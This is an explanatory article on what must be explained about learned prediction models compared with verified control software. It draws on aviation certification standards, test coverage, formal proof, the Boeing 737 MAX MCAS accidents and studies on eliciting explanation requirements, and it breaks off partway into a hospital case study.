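# What must be explained about learned prediction models, compared with conventional control software

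## Software written from requirements and models learned from data

Control software runs a machine's working functions, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude, keeping two trains apart or applying a car's brakes. Engineers have long written this software from requirements, which state what it must do, and authorities have accepted it on evidence that it meets them. To build a learned prediction model, engineers instead collect examples of inputs together with the right outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until it reproduces those examples closely. The function is often a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical settings, called weights, can run to many millions.

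Software written from requirements and models learned from data both run as computer programs. They differ in the answers people can give when a pilot, engineer, regulator or accident investigator asks why the program produced a certain output or why anyone should rely on it.

### From requirements to code

Development of conventional control software starts with requirements for the whole machine. Engineers divide these among the machine's systems, and then among items of hardware and software, until each item has requirements precise enough to build from. Verification means showing by review, test or proof that a product meets its requirements. Engineers verify single items first and work up to the complete system. They also record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it, so that a reader can trace a line of code back to its purpose.

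All this depends on somebody being able to write the requirement down. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, uses the word "pedestrian" to show how that can fail. A dictionary defines it as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Changing the word to "person" includes them, but the dictionary then offers "human", which doesn't help a program that receives only pixel values. The white paper acknowledges that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It causes the most trouble with images, speech and text, where the concept is furthest from the available data, and those are the tasks at which learning does best.

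A set of pictures labelled as pedestrians or lamp posts, for example, can replace part of a written specification. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset belongs to the specification and has to be correct, complete and consistent like the rest of it. The dataset can also introduce behaviour that nobody asked for.

### From data to weights

Write f for the function the engineers want, the one that gives the right output f(x) for every input x. They cannot code f, but they can gather pairs of x and f(x), often by having people label recorded inputs. Learning from such pairs is called supervised learning. The network computes an approximation of f, written f̂, which depends on its weights. Training usually begins with random weights and then repeats one cycle. The algorithm runs examples through the network and measures the average error over the n training examples,

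E = (1/n) · Σ m(f̂(x), f(x)),

where m is some measure of the distance between the network's output and the right one. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how E would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. There may be millions of such steps. Engineers use a second set of examples, the validation set, to choose among candidate networks, and hold back a third, the test set, to estimate how the chosen network performs on inputs it has never met.

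Nobody writes the rules of a learned model. Training sets its weights to values that together make the average error small. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of weights in a network that finds objects in 12-megapixel camera images at around 100 million. It is the public report on a project that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software, completed in 2021. In a paper for the heads of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that a flow-down of requirements may not fully describe how a learned model behaves, and that this behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process.

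After training, the engineers freeze the weights and convert the network to run on the onboard computer. EASA's *Concept Paper* of March 2024, the agency's guidance for machine learning, covers frozen models but excludes those that keep learning after approval. A frozen network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and other simple functions, and it gives the same output for the same input, as ordinary code does. However, processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a varying order, and rounding can then change the last digits of a result.

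Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". The randomness comes from the sampling of the data and from the training, so two training runs can produce different networks. Once frozen, each network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.

The network is also seldom the whole system. In Daedalean's system for spotting other aircraft, conventional code cuts the camera image into tiles before the network processes them, and then joins the network's detections into tracks.

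### One braking function, built both ways

Software written from requirements might use one rule to decide whether a car brakes for an obstacle ahead: brake if the time to contact, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2.0 s (the numbers here are illustrative). If the gap is 30 m and the closing speed is 20 m/s, the time to contact is 1.5 s, so the car brakes. The rule, applied to these two readings, is the reason for the output, and a driver could understand it. The rule also shows what the car would have done in other situations. It would not have braked if the gap had been 40 m or more at the same speed, or if the closing speed had been 15 m/s or less at the same gap.

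Suppose engineers train a network to decide when a car should brake, using driving records in which each scene consists of a camera image and radar readings, labeled with whether the car should brake. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the car brakes when it exceeds 0.5. For one scene the output is 0.83, and an engineer who repeats the arithmetic will get 0.83 again. The last step adds several hundred products of weights and intermediate values to get 1.59, which a fixed formula, 1/(1 + e^−1.59), turns into 0.83. The intermediate values come from earlier sums of the same kind, going back to the radar readings and the brightness of single pixels. None of these intermediate values has to correspond to a gap, a speed or a time to contact. The calculation fully accounts for the output, but it gives no reason that a person could use to judge whether the car was right to brake. Engineers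 also can't assume that braking is right in 83 of 100 such scenes unless someone has compared outputs with outcomes and found that it is.

Some learned models are easy to read. Cima and colleagues consider both a linear model with fewer than ten meaningful variables and a small decision tree almost fully transparent. A training algorithm given records reduced to gap, speed and road surface might produce this tree: on a dry road, brake below 1.9 s; on a wet road, brake below 2.7 s. Anyone can read this tree, but the 1.9 s threshold came from the data, and no engineer could trace it to a requirement.

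Rules written by hand can also be hard to read. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) recall in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that expert systems, an older kind of AI program that chained together rules supplied by specialists, grew too complex for their users to follow easily. So whether a function was written by hand or learned from data does not determine how easily people can read it. In practice, learned functions tend to be harder to read because the readable kinds of learned model do poorly on inputs such as camera images, which have hundreds of thousands of values. Cima and colleagues leave simple models aside because they assume such models could not reach the performance their applications need. For a braking function that takes two or three clean measurements, a project would do well to test that assumption first.

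### When the output is wrong

If the hand-written function fails to brake and the car hits the obstacle, the cause is something an engineer can identify and repair. A programmer may have typed 1.2 where the requirement had 2.0. The radar may have wrongly reported a gap of 60 m, which gives 3.0 s and no braking. A memory chip may have failed. Or every part may have worked as specified, and the requirement itself was wrong because 2.0 s was too short a limit for an icy road.

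Like conventional control software, a neural network can fail because of its sensors, its hardware or the code around it. It can also give a wrong output when all of these work and the network computes exactly the function it learned. Developers use statistics to show that such a model is good enough, for example that it errs in no more than one scene in 10,000. Over a million scenes, that rate allows about 100 errors. If a missed obstacle is one of them, there is no faulty line of code to find.

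Delseny and colleagues attribute these errors to three gaps between the function engineers want and the one they get. The chosen network type may be unable to represent the wanted function exactly. The training examples are only a sample of the world, so the best fit to them is not quite the best fit to everything else. And the training algorithm may not find the best weights even for those examples.

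A single missed obstacle may be a stray error that will not recur, or it may be the first sign of a pattern, such as a failure to detect white lorries against a bright sky. An engineer who knows only that the miss falls within the accepted error rate cannot tell which it is. Cima and colleagues therefore want explanations of failures that go deeper than the "admissible failure probability", so that developers can correct systematic errors and investigators have information to work with.

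### The conditions a model is built for

An error rate holds only for conditions like those in which engineers measured it, so they define an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. For the braking network, the ODD might list speeds, road types, weather and light. EASA asks for an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for the learned component, because the ODD determines which data the engineers must collect and what they must monitor in service. The conditions for Daedalean's aircraft detector include daylight from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, a height of at least 300 feet above the ground, and roll angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. Methods for defining an ODD are still new. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), whose authors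 include researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular language for describing ODDs on the grounds that developers have no further guidance.

The data must also cover the operational design domain (ODD) evenly. In a well-known story, which Cima and colleagues treat as folklore, a tank detector relied entirely on the time of day. If the system is meant to work at any hour, the dataset needs pictures with and without tanks from every hour. Counting both kinds of picture for each hour would have exposed the fault before training.

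Counting works only for conditions that somebody thought to list. An image tile of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours has 786,432 values. The pictures a real camera can take are a small part of all the possible combinations of those values, and nobody knows how to define the boundaries of that part. An input can therefore meet every condition in the ODD and still be unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from outside the distribution that the data represent. For the braking network, a horse-drawn cart on a dry road at noon might be such an input. The network will still output a number, such as 0.83 or 0.02, in the same form as for any other input. Statistical tests can flag suspicious inputs, but they provide evidence rather than a definite answer. The hand-written rule handles the cart more easily because it divides gap by speed for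 any obstacle the radar can measure.

### What an explanation is, and what it is for

Cima and colleagues found so many conflicting definitions of "explainability" that they described explanations by three properties rather than add another definition. One property is the object, meaning the thing explained. A system-level explanation covers how the whole system works, or why its developers expect it to work. An output-level explanation covers one result, such as the 0.83. Much of the research literature calls these "global" and "local", but the report avoids those words because "local" makes output-level explanations sound minor.

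Explanations also differ in their recipient, who in aviation may be a regulator, a designer, a pilot or an investigator. Beaudouin and colleagues give the case of a partly automated car that does not slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist and that she must step in. The engineer who later looks for the cause needs a detailed record of the car's processing, and neither of them could use the other's explanation.

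The remaining property is how much time and expertise the explanation demands, and replaying the arithmetic demands too much of both. Any deterministic model has a system-level explanation in its structure and weights and an output-level one in the calculation, so it is inaccurate to call a network inexplicable, but a person cannot take these explanations in. Shorter explanations leave things out, and how much they may omit depends on who is asking and how much time that person has. EASA has since built this into its definition of explainability, under which information must be understandable and reliable, and provided at a suitable level of detail and at the right time.

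Explaining an output is different from justifying reliance on it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the example of an AI system that recommends a stock. Facts about the company's business would explain the recommendation. The system's past successes are a reason to trust it, but they contain no information about this stock. Similarly, the braking network's error rate supports reliance on its output of 0.83 but does not show what in the scene produced that output. Conversely, an accurate explanation may reveal that a system produced its output for a bad reason, as it would have with the tank detector.

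Philosophers disagree about whether trust in a model should depend on its reasons or its reliability. The paper with the stock example favors the content of the model's reasons. *Beyond transparency* (2025) argues for an external standard, under which an algorithm's reliability can justify belief in its output without an examination of its inner workings. A good record is strong evidence about the next thousand scenes of the same kind, but weak evidence about an unfamiliar one like the horse-drawn cart, where knowing what the network responds to would help more.

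The two tasks also fall to different people. Judging reliability takes statistical and technical skill, so *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) assigns it to developers and the authorities that use a model, not to the people a decision affects. Lawyers use "justification" in yet another sense. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), it means the reasons someone gives for a single result after the fact, as distinct from the process that led to it.

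Anyone who accepts the 2.0 s limit and trusts the two readings can tell from the hand-written braking rule both why the car braked and why it was right to brake. The limit itself still needs to be justified, because the code gives no reason for it.

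## What verified control software explains and what it leaves out

A certified project should have on file the reason for the 2.0 s limit in the hand-written braking rule. The reason belongs with the records that link each requirement to its code and tests, which is called traceability. DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe finished in 2011, governs traceability for aircraft.

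### The links from requirement to code

DO-178C sets objectives and lets developers propose the activities that will meet them. The number of objectives depends on the software's design assurance level, which ranges from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level E software has no objectives to meet.

The reasoning behind the objectives is mostly implicit. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed it in *Explicate ’78*, working at NASA for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They wrote it as an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.

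At level D, developers must show that the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, correctly refine the aircraft designers' requirements for the software. They must also show that the executable code, the program that runs on the aircraft's computer, correctly refines the high-level requirements. From level C upwards, they must also account for the steps in between, which are the low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from, and the source code. People can later use each of these links to answer questions about the software.

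| Link | Question it answers | Lowest level that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements to high-level requirements | Is the software meant to do what the aircraft needs from it? | D |
| High-level to low-level requirements | How is the software meant to do it? | C |
| Low-level requirements to source code | What is this piece of code for? | C |
| High-level requirements to executable code | Does the program do what it should, even with abnormal inputs? | D |
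| High-level requirements to tests | Which test checked this requirement? | D |
| Tests to code structure | Did the tests run all of the code? | C |

Suppose the braking rule had gone through this process (the details are again illustrative). The system requirement is that the car stops short of a stationary obstacle on a dry road from any speed up to 50 km/h. The high-level requirement is to brake if the time to contact is below 2.0 s, and a review record contains the stopping distances an engineer used to calculate that figure. A low-level requirement is to divide the gap by the closing speed unless that speed is zero or negative.

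Engineers can follow the trace from requirements down to code to find requirements that nobody implemented. They can also follow it up from the code to learn what each part is for and to find code that no requirement calls for. An engineer who wonders why a line of code skips the division will find the low-level requirement, but no high-level requirement that mentions it. DO-178C calls such a low-level requirement a derived requirement. Developers must report derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, because a detail that suits the programmer may affect other parts of the system.

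Developers must also label and archive each version of the software and its documents so that an investigator can rebuild the exact program that flew. At levels B and A, they must have some of the links checked independently.

The trace explains the program better than it explains the standard. At Level D, the high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and be traceable. Level C adds three more properties. Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason why three properties should be enough at Level D and six at Level C. The committee that wrote DO-178C agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less about why.

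### Measuring how thorough the tests were

Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. The order matters because an engineer who wrote tests from the code would tend to treat whatever the code does as correct, and would not notice a requirement that the code leaves out.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the measures, which DO-178C keeps from its previous edition. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

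The decision "A and (B or C)" might mean that the car brakes if automatic braking is switched on (A) and either the time to contact is below 2.0 s (B) or the vehicle ahead has sent a crash warning by radio (C). One test in which the car brakes is enough to run the braking statement. Two tests, one with A and B true and one with only B true, make the decision true once and false once. But C is false in both, so they would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the radio warning.

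For each condition, MC/DC requires a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and give different outcomes. B can affect the outcome only when A is true and C is false. C can affect it only when A is true and B is false. A can affect it only when at least one of B and C is true. Because the pairs can share tests, four tests are enough.

| Test | A | B | C | Car brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
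| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. If the programmer had forgotten the radio warning, test 4 would fail.

In general, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With three conditions, the minimum is four tests instead of eight. With 36 conditions, MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests, whereas trying all of the roughly 69 billion combinations would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues report that five level A avionics units contained about 20,000 logical expressions. Four fifths of these had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more.

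The four tests can still miss a mistake. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", all four give the same results as before. The two versions differ only when A is false and C is true. In that case, the faulty version brakes even though the driver has switched automatic braking off. An engineer could catch this by replacing test 2 with a test in which only C is true. Both sets of four tests satisfy MC/DC, so full coverage is evidence of careful testing but does not prove that the decision is right.

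The measure is most informative when it falls short of 100%. If no test has run part of the code, the engineers may have overlooked a requirement when they wrote the tests. The code may also do something necessary that nobody wrote down, in which case the requirements need correcting. Or nobody may have asked for the code, such as a leftover from an earlier product, and it could act unexpectedly in flight. These checks rely on code that branches, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites a neural network for which one random input covered 100% of the code.

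### Proof and counterexamples

A formal proof covers all of a program's inputs, including the majority that tests leave untried, because engineers reason about the program mathematically instead of running it. The B method, which dates from the late 1980s, is one way to produce such a proof. Engineers write a specification in the language of logic and sets, including invariants (conditions that must always hold). They then add detail step by step until they can translate the result into a programming language. At every step, a software tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be true if the step is correct, and the engineers prove each one with the tool's help.

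For an operation that changes the system from state s to state s′, the central obligation is

if I(s) and P(s) are true, then I(s′) is true,

where I is the invariant and P is the condition under which the software may carry out the operation. Let n be the number of trains on a section of track, and let the invariant be n ≤ 1. The operation admits a train, so n becomes n + 1. If P is that the section is empty, n goes from 0 to 1 and the invariant survives. If the programmer forgets P, n could go from 1 to 2, and the proof fails. The argument holds for any section and any timetable, and nobody has to run a train to make it.

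Matra Transport International used the B method for the safety-critical software of Paris Metro line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998. The engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. After they completed the proof, no bugs were detected in functional validation, integration, on-site testing or later operation. According to CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), the software is still in use on the extended line. CLEARSY distributes the proof tool and so benefits from a favorable account, but it also quotes Claude Hennebert of RATP, the customer and metro operator, who called the software "almost perfect the first time" in 1998.

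A failed proof may not immediately show the engineer what would go wrong in practice, but a model checker can. It explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach, and if one breaks a stated property, it prints the steps that led there, which are called a counterexample.

Suppose a programmer wants to prevent braking for stray radar echoes, and makes the car wait for two readings in a row below 2.0 s. The radar takes ten readings a second, and the model checker tests whether the car always brakes within 0.3 s of the first reading below the limit. It might return the sequence 1.9 s, no reading, 1.7 s, no reading. Each missing reading resets the count, so the car does not brake. An engineer can replay these four steps and see which rule to change before a crash happens.

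Each added variable multiplies the number of states that model checking must cover, so engineers simplify the model to keep the check practical. The result holds for the real system only as far as the model resembles it.

Both techniques also depend on a written specification. A proof of the braking rule would succeed even if the 2.0 s limit were too short for an icy road. Line 14's record likewise means only that the code does what its specification states.

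Holloway and Graydon describe the same limit in DO-178C. If the system requirements overlook a hazard, developers who follow the standard may correctly implement bad requirements. They can conclude that correct software is safe only if a separate safety assessment has already ensured that the requirements include everything safety depends on. DO-178C has no objective that directly calls for evidence that the software requirements are complete. Such evidence would be hard to supply, because nobody has a full list of the situations a machine will encounter.

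### When pilots misread the automation

A specification may also describe the machine correctly but omit what its user will believe about it. An autopilot has many modes, such as climbing at a set rate or levelling off at a chosen altitude, and the same control can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the pilot believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. An automation surprise occurs when the aircraft does something the crew did not expect. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, found that even experienced crews had gaps in their knowledge of the modes. Crews had particular trouble when the automation changed mode without a direct command.

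In 1995, Everett Palmer of NASA described a case from a flight simulator. The crew of an MD-88 airliner had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet, and the captain set the autopilot to level off there. As the aircraft approached that height, the autopilot automatically switched to the mode that captures the altitude. An instant later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which returned the autopilot to a climb with no altitude to capture, and the aircraft flew through 5,000 feet. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but the altitude capture had armed, and his adjustment had cancelled it.

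John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, later gave a model checker two descriptions, one of the autopilot and one of how a pilot would expect it to behave. The tool found a sequence in which the two diverged, and it matched what had happened in the simulator. So formal methods can find this kind of problem if the specification includes the pilot's expectations. An ordinary proof that the autopilot follows its mode logic would have succeeded without revealing the problem.

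### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The MD-88 captain at least knew that the altitude mode existed. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that the FAA certified in March 2017, knew less about their aircraft's control software. The flight control computer contained a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Fortune (2020) reported that Boeing intended MCAS to make the aircraft feel like the previous 737 to its pilots. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, without a command from the pilots. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

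In October 2018, a mechanic fitted a replacement sensor to a 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the crew struggled to hold it up. A third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the two stabilizer trim cutout switches, which cut electrical power to the stabilizer controls. The crew landed safely. In the maintenance log, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches.

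The next day, with a different crew flying, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board.

#### What the safety analysts and the regulator knew

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA, describes how the records fell behind the design. Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, it added settings for low speeds in Revision D of the requirements. The safety assessment went only as far as Revision C, which covered only high speeds, but the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The team found no documented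 safety analysis of the later revisions. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment needed no update.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would correct the stabilizer immediately after each activation, so it concluded that several false activations were no worse than one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing kept such assumptions on separate sheets, outside the requirements database, with no obvious way to check whether they were still valid. Some requirements also had no trace. A complete trace would have connected the change in Revision D to the safety assessment and to the assumption about pilots, and someone would have had to re-examine both.

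The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, so it is not a clear example of sound software built to a poor specification.

The FAA knew little about MCAS. It at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of the function and could not judge what training it required. Fortune reported that in a 2012 test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the condition could be catastrophic. According to ASIS International's summary of the House report, Boeing concealed this result from the FAA and did not tell pilots that MCAS existed.

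#### The missing sentences

A few sentences in different documents would have filled most of these gaps. Pilots could have learned from the crew manual that MCAS may push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, may do so again after they correct it, and can be stopped with the cutout switches. The next Lion Air crew could have learned from the maintenance log that the previous crew had needed those switches. The training board and the safety analysts needed to know that MCAS now worked at low speed and that a single false reading could set it off repeatedly.

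Before the first crash, a third pilot supplied the useful part of the pilots' sentence in flight, and the plane landed safely. This is the best evidence that the sentence would have helped, but other evidence suggests it would not have been enough. The test pilot who took more than 10 seconds was working on the aircraft's development and presumably knew about MCAS. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure for unwanted stabilizer movement to the flight manual, and the Ethiopian crash happened four months later. The accident crews also faced other alarms. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised Boeing for analysing a false activation without properly considering what else the same sensor failure would set off in the cockpit.

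The sentence for the analysts and the regulator probably mattered more, because they could have had the aircraft changed. MCAS did not compare the two sensors, and its authority was not limited enough to contain the effect of a false reading. FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands first among the aircraft's safety issues, and both are design issues. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to design changes that improved safety.

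## Finding out who needs what explained and writing it as a requirement

The pilots, safety analysts and regulators of the 737 MAX each lacked different information about MCAS, and these gaps were easier to see after two crashes. Engineers can look for such gaps during design in five steps. They list the people who need explanations, record each person's task, expertise and available time, and collect the questions these people ask. They then write explanation requirements, each specifying what information a named recipient must receive about a system or one of its outputs. Finally, they agree with the recipients how to test each requirement.

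The steps are the same for software written from requirements and for learned prediction models, but a learned model raises additional questions, and some of the answers are harder to test.

### Listing the recipients

EASA's *Concept Paper* covers the start of this procedure in non-binding guidance. Under objective EXP-01, the company applying for approval lists everyone other than the end users who needs explanations of the system at any stage of its life. The list must cover at least engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, and it states their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, the company then describes what each group on the list needs explained. It identifies the end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, under a separate objective, CO-01.

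EXP-01 also requires the company to write down what it assumes about the recipients' training and skills. Boeing wrote down its assumptions about pilots too, but on sheets outside the requirements database. A list of recipients is more useful if each entry links to the requirements that depend on it.

Under EXP-02, explanations should at least strengthen the link between the model's inputs and outputs, help detect bias that remains in the trained model, and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour. These goals suit developers and certifiers, but none is meant for a passenger or for a person on the ground who is harmed by the system's output.

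Other lists do include such people. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) lists five groups from IEEE P7001, an engineering association's transparency standard: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. In TS 6254, a technical specification on explaining machine learning, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) distinguish ten roles, including the "AI subject", the data provider and the auditor. The law also entitles some recipients to an explanation, whether or not they ask for one.

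ISO/IEC acknowledge that the stakeholder roles they list overlap and that the list is incomplete. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* cites interviews in which researchers also found that stakeholders do not always fall into distinct groups. For example, an airline's maintenance engineer uses a system during an inspection and investigates it after a fault. Listing tasks is therefore safer than listing job titles.

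One job title can also cover people with different needs. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) reports interviews at two plants. Machine operators at the "interior solutions" plant wanted explanations much more often than operators at the "window solutions" plant, who would probably ask only after a defect or a production problem. Process engineers at the two plants differed less.

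An otherwise suitable explanation may be unusable because the recipient has too little time for it. A driver 1.5 s from an obstacle cannot read anything. Once the car has stopped, she can read a sentence, and the engineer who later examines the same event may have days. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, recommend less detail in an emergency for this reason. They add that too much detail can delay an operator's decisions even when nothing is wrong.

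### The questions they ask

The table gives examples for the braking function, first as a hand-written rule and then as a neural network. "Common" marks what people ask about both, and "new" marks what they ask only about the network.

| Recipient | Questions about conventional software | Questions about a learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the driver) | What is the function for? When does it not work? Is it on now? | Common: purpose, limits and current mode. New: How confident is it about this scene? How often is it wrong? |
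| Affected person (a cyclist the car hit) | What should the car have done? Did it follow its rules? | Common: what the car should have done. New: What in this scene made it fail to brake for me? Did the training data include cyclists like me? |
| Engineer | What is this code for? Which test failed? | Common: purpose and test results. New: What in the input produced this output? Which training examples shaped it? |
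| Regulator | Are the requirements adequate? Does the code meet them? Under what conditions may people use it? | Common: purpose, limits and evidence for each requirement. New: Do the data cover the operational design domain? What error rate should we expect on new inputs? |
| Investigator | What mode was it in? Did a part fail, or was the requirement wrong? | Common: mode, failed parts and faulty requirements. New: Why did it give this output? Is the error a stray one or part of a pattern? |

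The common questions are easy to neglect because answering them takes no special technique. The MD-88 captain misread his autopilot even though it followed written rules. *What Clinicians Want* (2019) records the view that rule-based algorithms are not opaque and need no added explanations of their outputs, but this may be true only for someone who can read the rules.

Learned models raise new questions about training data, which take the place of tracing conventional code to a requirement. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes an explanation of how a model used its inputs from one that also covers how the training data produced the model. Its example is a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A picture that highlights the turtle's shell shows an engineer what the robot responded to. To learn where else the robot will make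 the same mistake, and how to correct it, the engineer also needs to know what in the training data taught it to respond that way. Sheh and Monteath found that research on explanations had largely neglected the training data.

### Asking people who already use the software

The rows of such a table are guesses until somebody checks them with the recipients. Asking them is the simplest check, and researchers have tried this most often with everyday software. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2026) summarises two of these studies. In one, researchers classified the needs for explanation that users had volunteered in app reviews. In the other, researchers surveyed users of everyday software online. The survey respondents most often wanted to know how to operate the software, and next most often why it had behaved as it did. Fewer asked about unfamiliar terms, privacy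 and security, or the interface.

People can say what puzzles them about a product they use every day, and much of it would be in the "common" part of the table. However, users write reviews only after release, which is too late for a function that brakes a car. Reviews are also hard to act on. When Obaidi and colleagues asked 18 developers whether seeing the original review would help them implement a requirement, the answers ranged across the whole scale.

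Written descriptions of a system can help people identify what they need explained before they have a system to try. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026) gave 13 employees of a German electricity grid company 12 use cases, which are tables listing the steps a user and a system take to reach a goal. The employees wrote a note beside each step they wanted explained, and two researchers identified 153 explanation needs in the notes. The researchers classified the needs separately and agreed in 76% of cases, which suggests that the notes were fairly clear.

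Half of the use cases described Microsoft Teams, which the employees used daily, and half described Envilio, an electricity grid design program the company had only recently introduced. Envilio accounted for 105 of the needs and Teams for 48, although the Teams use cases had more steps. Burgath and colleagues suggest that the employees knew Teams better, or that Teams is more self-explanatory because it serves a wider public. If familiarity is the reason, anyone who asks only experienced users will miss the questions of new ones.

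Burgath and colleagues also compared their yield with those of earlier studies that used the same categories.

| Method | Needs per person | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading use cases | about 12 | 40 to 50 minutes |
| Interviews | about 12 | 34 minutes |
| Focus groups, one study | about 10 | 60 minutes |
| Focus groups, another study | about 5 | 54 minutes |
| Online survey | about 2 | less than reading use cases |

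The studies involved different people and different software, so the comparison is rough. The interviews and one set of focus groups come from *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025), a case study of personnel management software at a large German IT consultancy. In that study, interviews produced the largest number of distinct needs per participant for the time spent, while surveys produced the most needs overall but with more repetition. Participants also named more needs, and more varied ones, when they answered freely before seeing a list of categories.

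A high count does not establish that the needs are real. Obaidi and colleagues describe two ways direct questions distort the answers. People who imagine a situation may answer differently from how they would act in it, and people tend to say yes when offered an explanation because they do not think of the disadvantages, such as one more message on a crowded display. Burgath and colleagues have yet to check whether the needs their readers noted arise when people use the software. Simply asking users "would you like this explained?" will probably produce too many requirements.

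### Asking about a situation instead

Recipients can answer more concretely if the questions concern their work. In *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) presented scenarios to 16 stakeholders, asked what information they would want in each, and compared the answers with how people explain things to each other. The participants did not have to know anything about explanation methods. However, their answers concern imagined events, and 16 people cannot represent everyone with a role in a nuclear facility.

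Luckcuck and colleagues work through questions that people might ask a wheeled robot that patrols a store of radioactive waste and measures radiation near the steel drums. On its way from point A to point B, the robot detects an obstacle and goes to point C instead. The operator asks why it went to C instead of B. An inspector, who wants to know whether the robot would ever break a safety rule, asks why it cannot go to point X, which is too close to a drum. The operator's question is about one past action, but to answer the inspector, the robot has to try out an instruction internally and report which rule prevents it.

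In this design, the robot can answer both because it chooses among plans that engineers wrote in advance, using explicit statements about its surroundings. Luckcuck and colleagues restrict neural networks to narrower jobs, such as classifying camera images. If a network wrongly reports an obstacle, the robot can use its plans to explain the detour but not the mistaken detection. They suggest showing the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle so that she can judge for herself. They had not yet built the system when they proposed this.

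### Clinicians who could not say what they needed

Even good questions may not reveal what people need explained if those people have never used anything like the system. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of a Norwegian team preparing a learned model for use in a hospital. The model predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The researchers interviewed the developers eight times, observed ten of their meetings, and spent 73 hours watching clinicians at work.

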